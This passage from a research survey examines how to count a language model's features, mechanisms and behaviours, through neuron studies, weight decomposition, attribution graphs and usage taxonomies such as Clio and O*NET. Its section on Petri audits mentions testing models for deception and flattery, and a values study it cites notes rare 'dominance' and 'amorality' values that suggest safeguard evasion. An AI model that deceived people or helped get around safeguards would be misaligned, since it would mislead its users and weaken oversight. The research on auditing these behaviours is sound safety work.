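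Some of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image network behind several early examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after architectural changes of the kind that help deep layers learn, with the same training data and model size. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron in a small version responded to many kinds of car, while a larger version had different neurons for different cars.

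That result complicates using the number of neurons as the total. If language models behave the same way, the number reflects how finely the network divides its subject matter, and the developer fixes it before training. A wider model trained on the same text would have more neurons but might not represent more things. Dictionary size raises a similar problem, although neurons are at least part of the model being explained.

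Tigges and colleagues tested the idea more systematically. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes", each a distinct computational role. Most neurons had only one mode, or one with a much larger causal effect than the others, and the rest had a few. Neurons had most of their effect when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

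They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the damage from silencing the neuron, measured against the most that the procedure could have restored.
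- A model wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is lenient, because even a rough description can separate the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random text. The simulation test is stricter, but it leaves out weak activations. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In one example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Modes that common text seldom triggers are easy to miss, so the estimated number of modes per neuron may be too low. Prompts that contain a new random pattern for the model to learn on the spot might bring out other roles, as testingthewaters suggested.

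Counting a neuron's functions by what it writes, instead of what activates it, can also change the total. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model toward "John" in two unrelated settings: the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two functions if they are counted by input, but only one if they are counted by output. An existing automatic description of when it activates does not mention John. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

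### Larger models use more neurons per token

Part of the evidence for counting neurons is that a model needs few of them at a time. In a single model, silencing 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts, testing how many neurons each model had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss at 2.9%.

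In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed per token still rose:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
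| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Explaining everything that contributes to one token therefore takes more reading in a larger model, even if every neuron is perfectly clear.

The 92.2% figure also leaves out the shared expert. In each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and all 512 neurons in the shared expert, for a total of 832 of 4,608, or 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them. That is about 22,000 per token over 40 layers, far fewer than the 286,000 in the largest Gemma 3 model, which is dense.

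Expert neurons may look clean partly because of the router. An expert processes only the tokens that the router sends it, and if those are already similar, its neurons will look selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a simple clustering method, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The inneratom-ai post does not include this test for the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

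### Where superposition could still apply

Even if each neuron had only one function, the model could still have superposition. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, hold that the model's features are combinations of neurons, and that each neuron contributes to multiple features in ways that depend on context. On this view, the number of neurons does not limit the number of features.

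The disagreement is over whether later parts of the network use such combinations as units. In the best-known example, from *Zoom In*, a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah, originally thought this stored the car for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network reads that combination, and knows of no second published circuit of the right form. This weakens the example considerably, but language models may still have such circuits, and the toy networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues did learn superposition.

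Models plausibly use combinations of neurons to recall facts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a person can still understand how the model recalls it. But if each fact draws on many neurons and each neuron serves many facts, we can't infer from the number of neurons how many facts the model can recall, or how many separate mechanisms it uses to recall them.

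### Splitting the weights into components

A neuron count also leaves out attention. The neurons of Llama 3.1 8B account for about 5.6 billion of its 8 billion parameters, and much of the rest is in the attention layers. Adding the number of attention heads would not correct this, because several heads can share one computation and one head can contribute to several.

Parameter decomposition applies one method to both kinds of layer. It divides the weights themselves into components, each of which the model needs on only a small share of inputs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a version called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. For each weight matrix $W$, the method learns a sum of simple pieces:

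$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{T}$$

Component $c$ measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is in its input and writes a corresponding amount of $u_c$. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. The components must add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder that training keeps as unimportant as possible.

A second network estimates each component's causal importance $g_c$ on each token, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs all of it). The researchers then scale every component by a mask $m_c$ and run the model with the altered weights:

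$$W' = \sum_{c=1}^{C} m_c\, u_c v_c^{T}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

If the importances are right, the output should barely change for any permitted choice of masks. If two components cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so both must count as needed. There are too many combinations of masks to try them all, so training uses some random masks and some that an optimizer chooses to change the output as much as possible. One penalty keeps the importances low, and another discourages components that the model needs on many tokens.

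This design should make the count less prone to feature splitting. An SAE can replace one broad latent with ten narrow ones, each of which fully substitutes for it on some of its inputs. Components have to add up to the original weights, so ten full-strength copies would exceed the total. If each copy had a tenth of the strength, the model would need all ten on every relevant input, and the penalty on importance would favor merging them. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting than with transcoders.

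### What fixes the number of components

The researchers allowed 38,912 components across the model's 24 weight matrices, leaving out the tables that encode and decode tokens. After training, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, about 205 were in use at each token. There were fewer live components than the model's 12,288 neurons, even though the components also cover attention.

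The upper limit therefore did not set the count, which still depends on how heavily the researchers weighted each penalty and on the threshold for counting a component as alive. They are not confident that their penalties are the best ones.

The count can be too low because one component may contain several mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network with 64 circuits in eight groups, where the sum of the circuits in a group is a matrix as simple as any one of them. Without the penalty on frequent use, nothing would push the method to return more than eight components. Even with that penalty, they saw signs that some components in the language model did two unrelated things, one when the input pointed along $v_c$ and another when it pointed the opposite way.

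The count can also be too high, because one mechanism may need components in several matrices. The researchers developed a way to cluster such components but rarely used it, because most components were interpretable on their own.

The decomposition also misses part of what the model does. With every component switched on, the decomposition's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. When the researchers kept only the components they estimated were needed, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that range after 8–12% of its training.

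Masks chosen to do damage produced larger errors. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the difference between the two models' predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical. It was 0.83 after an optimizer had searched for harmful masks for 20 steps, and 25 after 160 steps. Some components that look dispensable therefore matter in combination, so the count of 205 components per token is probably too low. The researchers doubt that complete robustness to such masks would be desirable, but they have no precise standard for how much robustness is enough.

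The 24 matrices contain about 28 million weights, or one live component for every 2,800 weights. At the same ratio, a model with a trillion parameters would have about 350 million live components. But this estimate is very sensitive to which layer the ratio comes from. The four layers are the same size, yet they had 3,709, 848, 1,943 and 3,472 live components. Using the second layer's ratio gives about 120 million, and using the first layer's gives about 520 million. Nobody knows whether the ratio stays constant as models grow, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate.

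### Decomposing larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried VPD on individual matrices from larger models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. They tested the components with an intruder task, in which a language model saw four passages on which a component was active and one from a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

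| Model and matrix | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input, layer 0 | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output, layer 13 | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, attention output, layer 17 | 57% | 22% |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were about as hard to interpret as random sets of passages. Cao and colleagues ran VPD as a baseline for their own method, and it may do better with more tuning. They tried stricter definitions of when a component is active, but VPD's scores on the larger models stayed near chance.

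ASPD works better at this scale partly because its components are trained to reproduce the output of the one matrix under study, while VPD's are trained largely on their effect on the model's final output, many layers later. ASPD also ties each component to a feature in the residual stream and uses one sparse encoder to determine when both are active. ASPD's components also had more precise effects. In Qwen3-8B, removing the components most closely linked to a chosen feature caused damage that was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as the damage from removing random components. For VPD the ratio was 0.9.

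ASPD is less suited to counting than VPD because it works more like a dictionary. It has exactly as many components as features, and the researchers choose that number, along with the number active per token. They used 36,864 components for each of the matrices in Gemma and Qwen. They also dropped VPD's requirements that the components add up to the original weights and that the model tolerate removing any combination of components, because these gave mixed or worse results. Without those requirements, the argument that components should resist splitting no longer applies.

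Cao and colleagues also decomposed each of GPT-2 small's 72 weight matrices into 6,144 components, for a total of 442,368. The model has 36,864 neurons, so this is 12 components per neuron, compared with about 0.8 in the VPD decomposition of the four-layer model. The two models differ, but the 15-fold gap is due more to the methods than to how much each model contains.

The GPT-2 decomposition recovered known mechanisms from a well-studied task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. For example, some components responded to repeated names, and others suppressed attention to the wrong name. Some components were broader than the researchers expected. One represented "a token following a name", although they had hoped for something more specific, such as "a token following John". A decomposition with more components might have separated these cases, which would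 have raised the total again.

### Circuits, one prompt at a time

A mechanism usually needs several neurons or weight components working together. To find out which ones work together, researchers draw attribution graphs. Each node is a unit that is active on a particular prompt, and each connection shows how much one unit's activity contributes to another's. Ameisen and colleagues used transcoder features as the nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B directly.

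Arora and colleagues first studied subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They scored each neuron's contribution to the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, kept the top-scoring neurons as the circuit, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. If $m(M)$ is the preference in the full model, $m(C)$ the preference with only the circuit $C$ intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference with every neuron at its average, then

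$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone is enough to produce the behavior. The researchers also removed the circuit and kept everything else, to check that the circuit contained all the neurons that mattered. Circuits of about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both tests and were about as small as those built from SAE latents. Earlier comparisons needed circuits about 100 times as large because they used the MLP's output after it had mixed the neurons together.

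The connections are much more numerous. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, it took about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

They then traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

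The number 257 comes from one prompt and one set of analysis choices. Arora and colleagues included a neuron if it accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's top five answers, so a lower threshold would have added more. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand. A graph counts the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so a longer prompt can have more nodes without involving any new parts of the model. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so it can show what information an attention head carried but not why the head attended to particular tokens.

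Adding up the graphs for many prompts doesn't give a total either. If every prompt used 257 neurons that no other prompt used, about 1,800 prompts would exhaust all 458,752 neurons in the model. Llama can answer far more than 1,800 questions, so the graphs must overlap heavily. One "say a capital" neuron affected the answers across the researchers' 50 state-capital questions, and by varying its strength they could make the model name the state instead of its capital in most of them. Those 50 graphs could represent one circuit with 50 inputs, or several related circuits. Deciding which requires a rule for when two graphs show the same circuit, and the graphs don't provide one.

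A list of circuits that held for every prompt would avoid this problem, and in principle researchers could read it from the weights. Turner and colleagues tried this with a one-layer transformer. They calculated the direct connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs, then scored each connection by how strongly it affected the model's predictions and whether it improved them. But features share a limited space, so the weights contain strong connections between unrelated features, which Turner and colleagues call interference weights.

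In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, Anthropic's researchers found many connections that went unused because the features they linked were never active together in millions of tokens. They suspected that these connections were interference, but an unused connection could also belong to a circuit for something absent from those tokens. Anyone counting circuits from the weights would have to tell these cases apart, which would take more text for rarer circuits.

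## Counting behaviors with lists of tasks

Researchers can also estimate how much a model contains without looking inside it, by listing its behaviors. Making such a list usually takes four steps:

1. Choose a source of tasks, such as tests, job descriptions or records of real conversations.
2. Describe each task in a few words, or group similar examples and describe each group.
3. Merge descriptions that mean the same thing.
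4. Decide how much detail to keep, and count the categories at that level.

Each step involves a choice that can change the total. Suppose a log contains requests to fix a Python program, fix a JavaScript program and translate a poem. These are three tasks if the programming language matters, and two if all debugging counts as one task.

A task also specifies only part of a behavior. It identifies a class of inputs, but listing it doesn't show that the model handles all those inputs in the same way.

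### Tests and job descriptions

By 2022, researchers had assembled large collections of tasks for testing language models. BIG-bench had hundreds of tasks from many contributors, and Super-NaturalInstructions had more than a thousand, each with written instructions. The people who compiled these collections decided what counted as one task, so an entry could be as narrow as a single kind of puzzle or as broad as translation between two languages. A collection grew when people added tasks to it, whether or not models could do anything new.

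Job descriptions offer a much longer list. O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, breaks occupations down into tasks. In release 30.2, its *Task Statements* had 18,796 rows, each linking a task to an occupation. Release 26.1 had 19,259, so the total changes as the editors revise the database.

The tasks vary in how specific they are. One task for cardiologists is to calculate the areas of heart valves from the speed of blood flow, and another is to answer patients' questions about their health. Many tasks are also similar across occupations, so O\*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026) includes files that link them to broader layers of work activities. The most specific of these layers has 2,083 activities, according to Singulariki's *What work is made of*, or about one for every nine tasks. The database also rates occupations on 35 skills. A count of what human work consists of could therefore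 be about 19,000, 2,000 or 35, depending on whether it counts tasks, activities or skills.

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, used the O\*NET tasks to classify a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Because the list is long, they arranged it as a tree, and a language model worked down the branches to find the most relevant task for each conversation. They counted a task only if it came up in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. This rule protects users' privacy but removes rare tasks. A task that came up once in every 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in the sample, too few to be counted.

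Anthropic has since repeated the exercise several times for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai, about 16% of the O\*NET list. The ten most common made up 0.05% of the list but accounted for 24% of conversations. The Decoder reported that their share of conversations had fallen to 19% by February 2026. A fixed list is useful for tracking such changes, even if its length is somewhat arbitrary.

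### Clusters of real conversations

Researchers can build categories from the conversations themselves instead of sorting conversations into an existing list. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic uses to do this. A language model summarizes what each user asked for, leaving out private details, and an embedding model turns each summary into a vector. K-means then divides the vectors into $k$ clusters, and a language model names each one. The language model then groups the clusters into broader categories, and those into still broader ones.

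Clio produced thousands of clusters from a million Claude.ai conversations. But analysts choose the number of clusters, $k$, based partly on the size of the dataset. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because they could help people work out how much coordinated misuse would go unnoticed. To estimate the cost of running Clio, Tamkin and colleagues assumed 100,000 conversations and an average of 100 per cluster, which gives 1,000 clusters. At the same average size, a million conversations would give 10,000 clusters, even if people were asking for the same things.

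Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as "fundamentally a continuous manifold", in which one type of conversation shades into the next. Such a space has no clearly separate groups whose number would be a natural choice for $k$, and k-means will divide it into however many clusters the user specifies.

The categories can still be accurate. The researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio reconstructed the broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. This test checks whether Clio assigns conversations to the right categories, but not whether the number of clusters is right. The method doesn't guarantee that each cluster is unique, so several may describe the same behavior.

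Asking a different question about the same conversations produces a different list. In the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by their main output, such as an explanation, a report or a recipe. The scheme has just over 30 categories, and 93% of conversations produced an output that fit one of them.

### Lists that models generate

A list based on conversations can include only what people have asked for. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, instead had a language model invent tasks to probe another model or itself. The system scored the answers automatically, and people who reviewed a sample of the scores mostly agreed with them. The method found thousands of capabilities and some surprising failures across models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families.

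This could reveal behaviors that no user has yet prompted. But even with agreement about the scores, the total depends on which tasks the scientist model proposes, how long it runs, and how different two tasks must be to count separately.

Models can also organize tasks that people have written. *EvalTree* (2025) builds a tree of capabilities from a benchmark, a set of test questions. A language model describes the capability that each question tests, and an embedding model turns the descriptions into vectors. A clustering procedure then divides the questions into groups and subgroups, and a language model names each group by summarizing the capabilities in it.

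The tree is used to find a model's weaknesses by measuring its performance on every branch. The number of capabilities depends on which level you count, from one for the whole benchmark at the top to one for each question at the bottom. The largest possible count is therefore the number of questions people wrote.

The sizes of the four kinds of list are hard to compare because each uses a different unit:

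| Kind of list | Source of the tasks | Size | What one entry covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark collections | Researchers | Hundreds to more than a thousand | A test or set of examples |
| O\*NET | US occupations | 18,796 | A duty within one occupation |
| Clio clusters | Conversations with Claude | Thousands | A type of request |
| Automated capability discovery | A language model | Thousands | A capability that the model's tasks reveal |

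All of these totals are far below the estimates of a billion or more features, but one entry on a list can cover an enormous amount of knowledge. For example, "answer geography questions" could include both naming London's boroughs and locating San Francisco's coffee shops. The lower totals therefore don't imply that a model has far fewer behaviors than features.

### One week of conversations at several levels

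A single dataset shows how much the level of detail matters. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) applied Clio's methods to a random sample of 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended substantially on judgment or personal circumstances. They classified these by the task the user requested and the values Claude expressed, such as "transparency" or "patient wellbeing". A value was any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to guide an answer, whether or not Claude mentioned it.

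| Level | Categories of task | Categories of value |
|---|---|---|
| Most detailed | 6,745 | 3,307 |
| Next | 458 | 266 |
| Next | 30 | 26 |
| Broadest | (no fourth level) | 5 |

The same conversations contain 30, 458 or 6,745 tasks, depending on where one stops. For values, the largest total is 661 times the smallest.

The researchers set much of this structure in advance. Their procedure aims to shrink the list by the same factor at each step:

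$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

Here $n_l$ is the number of categories at level $l$, $n_{\text{base}}$ and $n_{\text{top}}$ are the numbers at the most detailed and broadest levels, and $L$ is the number of levels. With 6,745 tasks at the bottom and 30 categories at the top, the formula gives about 450 for the middle level. The actual number was 458, so the middle count mostly reflects the counts at the top and bottom.

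For values, the researchers asked for four levels with five categories at the top. The formula gives targets of about 380 and 44 for the two middle levels, but the procedure returned 266 and 26. The targets are loose because Clio's standard prompts let the model propose 50% to 150% of the requested number of categories. If the researchers had asked for ten categories at the top, the middle targets would have been about 478 and 69.

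The most detailed level is arbitrary too. To build the list of values, a language model wrote a label of one to four words for each value it identified, and the researchers removed labels that appeared in only one or a few conversations. "Technical competence", "technical precision" and "precision" all have separate labels. The "autonomy" of individuals, teams, patients and learners also has four separate labels, which could be four values or one value in four settings.

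Whether there is a long tail depends on the level at which values are grouped. The five most common values make up 0.15% of the 3,307 labels but nearly 24% of all occurrences, while three-quarters of the labels each came up less than 0.04% of the time. At the broadest level, the least common of the five categories still accounts for 11.1% of occurrences, so a count made only at that level would find no rare values.

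The levels in such a hierarchy also don't correspond to a consistent amount of detail. Tamkin and colleagues illustrate this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. One user asked a multiple-choice question about the American colonists' grievances against England. Clio placed it in a narrow cluster for multiple-choice questions on history and politics, then in a broader one for multiple-choice questions on any subject, and finally under academic writing, research and education. But Clio placed a request for help with the game *Minecraft* in "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design" at both the narrowest and the broadest level. It put a question about philosophy and another about training a language model on less hardware in the same top-level category, for explaining concepts and solving problems.

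### Scenarios for safety audits

Safety researchers also make lists of behaviors, but their aim is to find dangerous ones. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models, and tried it on 14 models with 111 seed instructions, each describing a scenario or behavior to investigate. An auditor model makes a plan and holds a conversation with the model under test in a simulated setting. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dimensions so that researchers can quickly find the most worrying cases.

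Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic. Its list of scenarios has grown. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 in January 2026, and a third-party summary, *Petri*, gives a total of 362 for the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. The list grew because auditors added scenarios, which doesn't show whether the models acquired new behaviors. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* also lets users write their own scenarios, called seeds, or choose from the built-in ones.

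The number of seeds is not a count of behaviors either. Ten scenarios might all test for deception, while a single long conversation might reveal deception, flattery and a willingness to help with a crime. In Bloom, another tool from Anthropic, the two numbers are separate because a researcher specifies one behavior and the tool generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs.

These lists cover only behaviors that auditors thought of, so they don't estimate the total number of behaviors. Statistical corrections for missing items usually rely on how often each item turns up in a sample, but people choose seeds they expect to be revealing. Passing all 362 scenarios is therefore weak evidence about behaviors that nobody thought to test.

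### Behaviors missing from the lists

A list of human jobs leaves out whatever people don't do for a living. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report, about 35% of chat conversations on weekdays were for personal use, and just under half at weekends. Clio found one cluster of people asking Claude to interpret dreams and another asking it to run fantasy role-playing games. A classifier can assign these to the nearest occupation, but that makes the list look more complete than it is. Handa and colleagues point out that O\*NET describes the US economy and can't include new kinds of work that AI might create.

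Job descriptions also omit behaviors too small for anyone to think of as tasks. To predict text, a model has to close quotation marks, match verbs to their subjects and continue numbered lists. The numerical-sequence cluster that Michaud and colleagues found is a good candidate for a behavior, though not for a job. Models do these things constantly, so leaving them out could exclude much of what researchers want to explain.

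Records of use have a different gap, because people don't ask for everything a model can do. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), the range of tasks a language model could in theory perform is much broader than the range people bring to Claude. The 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai therefore don't measure how much of the O\*NET list the model can do. Some of the remaining tasks require a body, and others may have had too few requests.

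How often people use a model for a task is also a poor guide to the task's importance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a November 2026 study of 207,049 sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the researchers' Claude sessions, but surveyed scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

The most serious omissions for safety are behaviors that nobody has prompted or that appear too rarely to form a cluster. Huang and colleagues found a few undesirable values, including "dominance" and "amorality", which suggested that some users had got around Claude's safeguards. Most of these appeared in about 0.01% of the 308,210 conversations, or roughly 30. A value ten times rarer would have appeared in about three, and the privacy filter might have removed it. Tamkin and colleagues warn that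 Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent and is unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They switch off the minimum cluster size for safety investigations, but the method still looks for patterns across many conversations.

Huang and colleagues note that usage lists also cannot cover a model before its release, because there are no conversations to analyze. Even after release, these lists may miss new forms of use. Anthropic changed its methods for the June 2026 report because Claude was carrying out long tasks by itself in more and more sessions, and chat transcripts no longer fully captured them. Anthropic expects that AI systems may increasingly interact with one another in ways that simple classifiers can't interpret.

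### Several behaviors under one label

Most usage lists classify requests, and a model can respond to similar requests in very different ways. Clio's interface can show what share of each cluster Claude refused, so a cluster may contain both answers and refusals. Anyone counting clusters would treat answering and refusing as one behavior.

A list of values comes closer to describing what the model does, but it has a similar problem. Claude was especially likely both to strongly support and to resist users who expressed a wish for "creative freedom". Huang and colleagues suggest that the response depended on context, because a user might want creative freedom in a new career or as a way to obtain violent content. The label also doesn't establish that the model holds the value. If Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, the method may record "religious devotion", even though the user supplied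 the aim.

Handa and colleagues gave each conversation one O\*NET task, even though several often fit. When they allowed more than one, the overall pattern of use was very similar. That supports their conclusions about which occupations use AI, but it doesn't show that each label covers a single behavior. The most common task on Claude.ai in November 2025, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6% of use. That label could cover anything from adding a missing bracket to finding out why two parts of a program interfere with each other.

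Researchers could divide such labels further. The January 2026 Economic Index also sorts conversations into five types of interaction, such as the user handing over the whole task or refining the result with Claude. Combining these with the 3,000 work tasks would allow up to 15,000 categories, and some categories for the same task would differ substantially. When people produced a blog post or article by chatting with Claude, the median conversation took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work more independently, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. Claude mostly responds to corrections in a long chat, but with one prompt it has to plan the piece and judge the draft by itself.

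Finer labels can also split one behavior into several. Claude might shorten an email for a lawyer and for a nurse in much the same way, but a list of occupational tasks could count this as two behaviors. In the study of values, "helpfulness" and "transparency" came up across most kinds of task, so listing them separately for each kind would multiply the total without adding any new behavior.

Even within a perfectly consistent category of inputs and outputs, the model may use different mechanisms. A model that answers 144 when asked for 12 times 12 may have memorized the answer or calculated it, and the answer looks the same either way.

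## How behaviors map onto mechanisms

A model can have more behaviors than mechanisms or fewer, so researchers cannot count its mechanisms by listing its behaviors. Behaviors can far outnumber mechanisms because a model can combine a modest number of skills into an enormous number of behaviors, or use the same mechanism in many settings. A model can also have several mechanisms for one behavior, which raises the number of mechanisms relative to behaviors.

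### Combining skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a mathematical account of how models might come to combine skills. In the theory, understanding a piece of text takes $k$ skills, drawn at random from a long list. A sentence with an ambiguous "they", for example, might require a grasp of pronouns and some knowledge of city councils. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood the text. Its competence at a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly on texts that require that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills is the share for texts that require both.

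The central assumption is that mistakes on these questions track the model's excess loss, the part of its prediction error that doesn't come from the unpredictability of language. Because each text involves a random selection of skills, few skills can account for much more than their share of the mistakes.

To extend this to combinations, Arora and Goyal join the texts in pairs. A joined text requires $2k$ skills, which can be grouped into $k$ random pairs. The model fails a joined text if it fails either half, so its failure rate at most doubles. If the excess loss then halves, the theory guarantees the same competence at pairs as it did at single skills. Under the scaling law they use, the excess loss roughly halves when the model and its training data both grow tenfold. A model should therefore handle pairs of skills after this tenfold growth as well as it handled single skills before,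 and sets of four after hundredfold growth.

The number of combinations quickly exceeds anything a training text could contain. As an illustration, suppose a model has 1,000 skills and can use any four of them together:

$$\binom{1000}{4} = \frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998 \times 997}{4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} \approx 41 \text{ billion}$$

That is about 41 million combinations for every skill. A model with a trillion parameters would have only 24 parameters per combination, so it could hardly have a separate mechanism for each. But a single skill, such as using a metaphor, probably takes many mechanisms. Combining skills may take additional mechanisms, and the theory doesn't specify how a model does this.

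Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora, tested real models in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They collected 101 language skills with Wikipedia entries or listings, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and dueling. Given $k$ random skills and a topic, a model had to write a text of at most $k-1$ sentences that illustrated all the skills. Full marks required every skill, the right topic, a sensible text and the right length. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers checked some by hand. Each model had three attempts at each combination, and the best one counted.

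| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |

The stricter version left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the answer mentioned its name. Yu and colleagues used it to estimate whether GPT-4 could have seen the combinations before. Since GPT-4's training text is secret, they estimated from a public text collection how often an average skill ($p_s$) and topic ($p_t$) occur, and how many sentences ($L$) there are. For five skills, the expected number of examples per combination is at most

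$$p_s^5\, p_t\, L \approx 0.0144^5 \times 0.0022 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \approx 0.07$$

The text would therefore contain at most 7% of the combinations, while GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%, so at least about two-fifths of its successes were new combinations. For six skills, the figures are 0.1% and 8%, so nearly all of its successes were new. The calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers could check only for pairs.

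GPT-4 therefore produced behaviors for which it had no examples to memorize. But it failed on about half of the four-skill combinations, so counting every possible combination overestimates the number of behaviors.

Newer tests also give mixed results. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) taught a small Llama model two logical skills separately by training a new token for each. The model could then use both in one text with high accuracy, although it had never trained on them together. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave open models examples of simple tasks in the prompt and asked them to perform a task that combined the skills. These models generally struggled to recognize and assemble the right skills, and the simple examples could even make them perform worse.

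### One mechanism in many settings

Behaviors also outnumber mechanisms when a model reuses a mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. The last-digit pathway depends on a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, in either order, and promotes answers ending in 5. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 200 fit this description, so if each sum counts as a behavior, the feature contributes to 200 behaviors.

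The researchers also found the feature at work in text that doesn't look like arithmetic:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation ended. The observation began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the answer was 45.
- In a table of business costs, each entry was about $8,970 more than the last, and the feature was active where the next cost was due.
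- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped to predict the year. Counting 36 years from 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995.

For the citation, replacing the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998, so the feature affected the answer.

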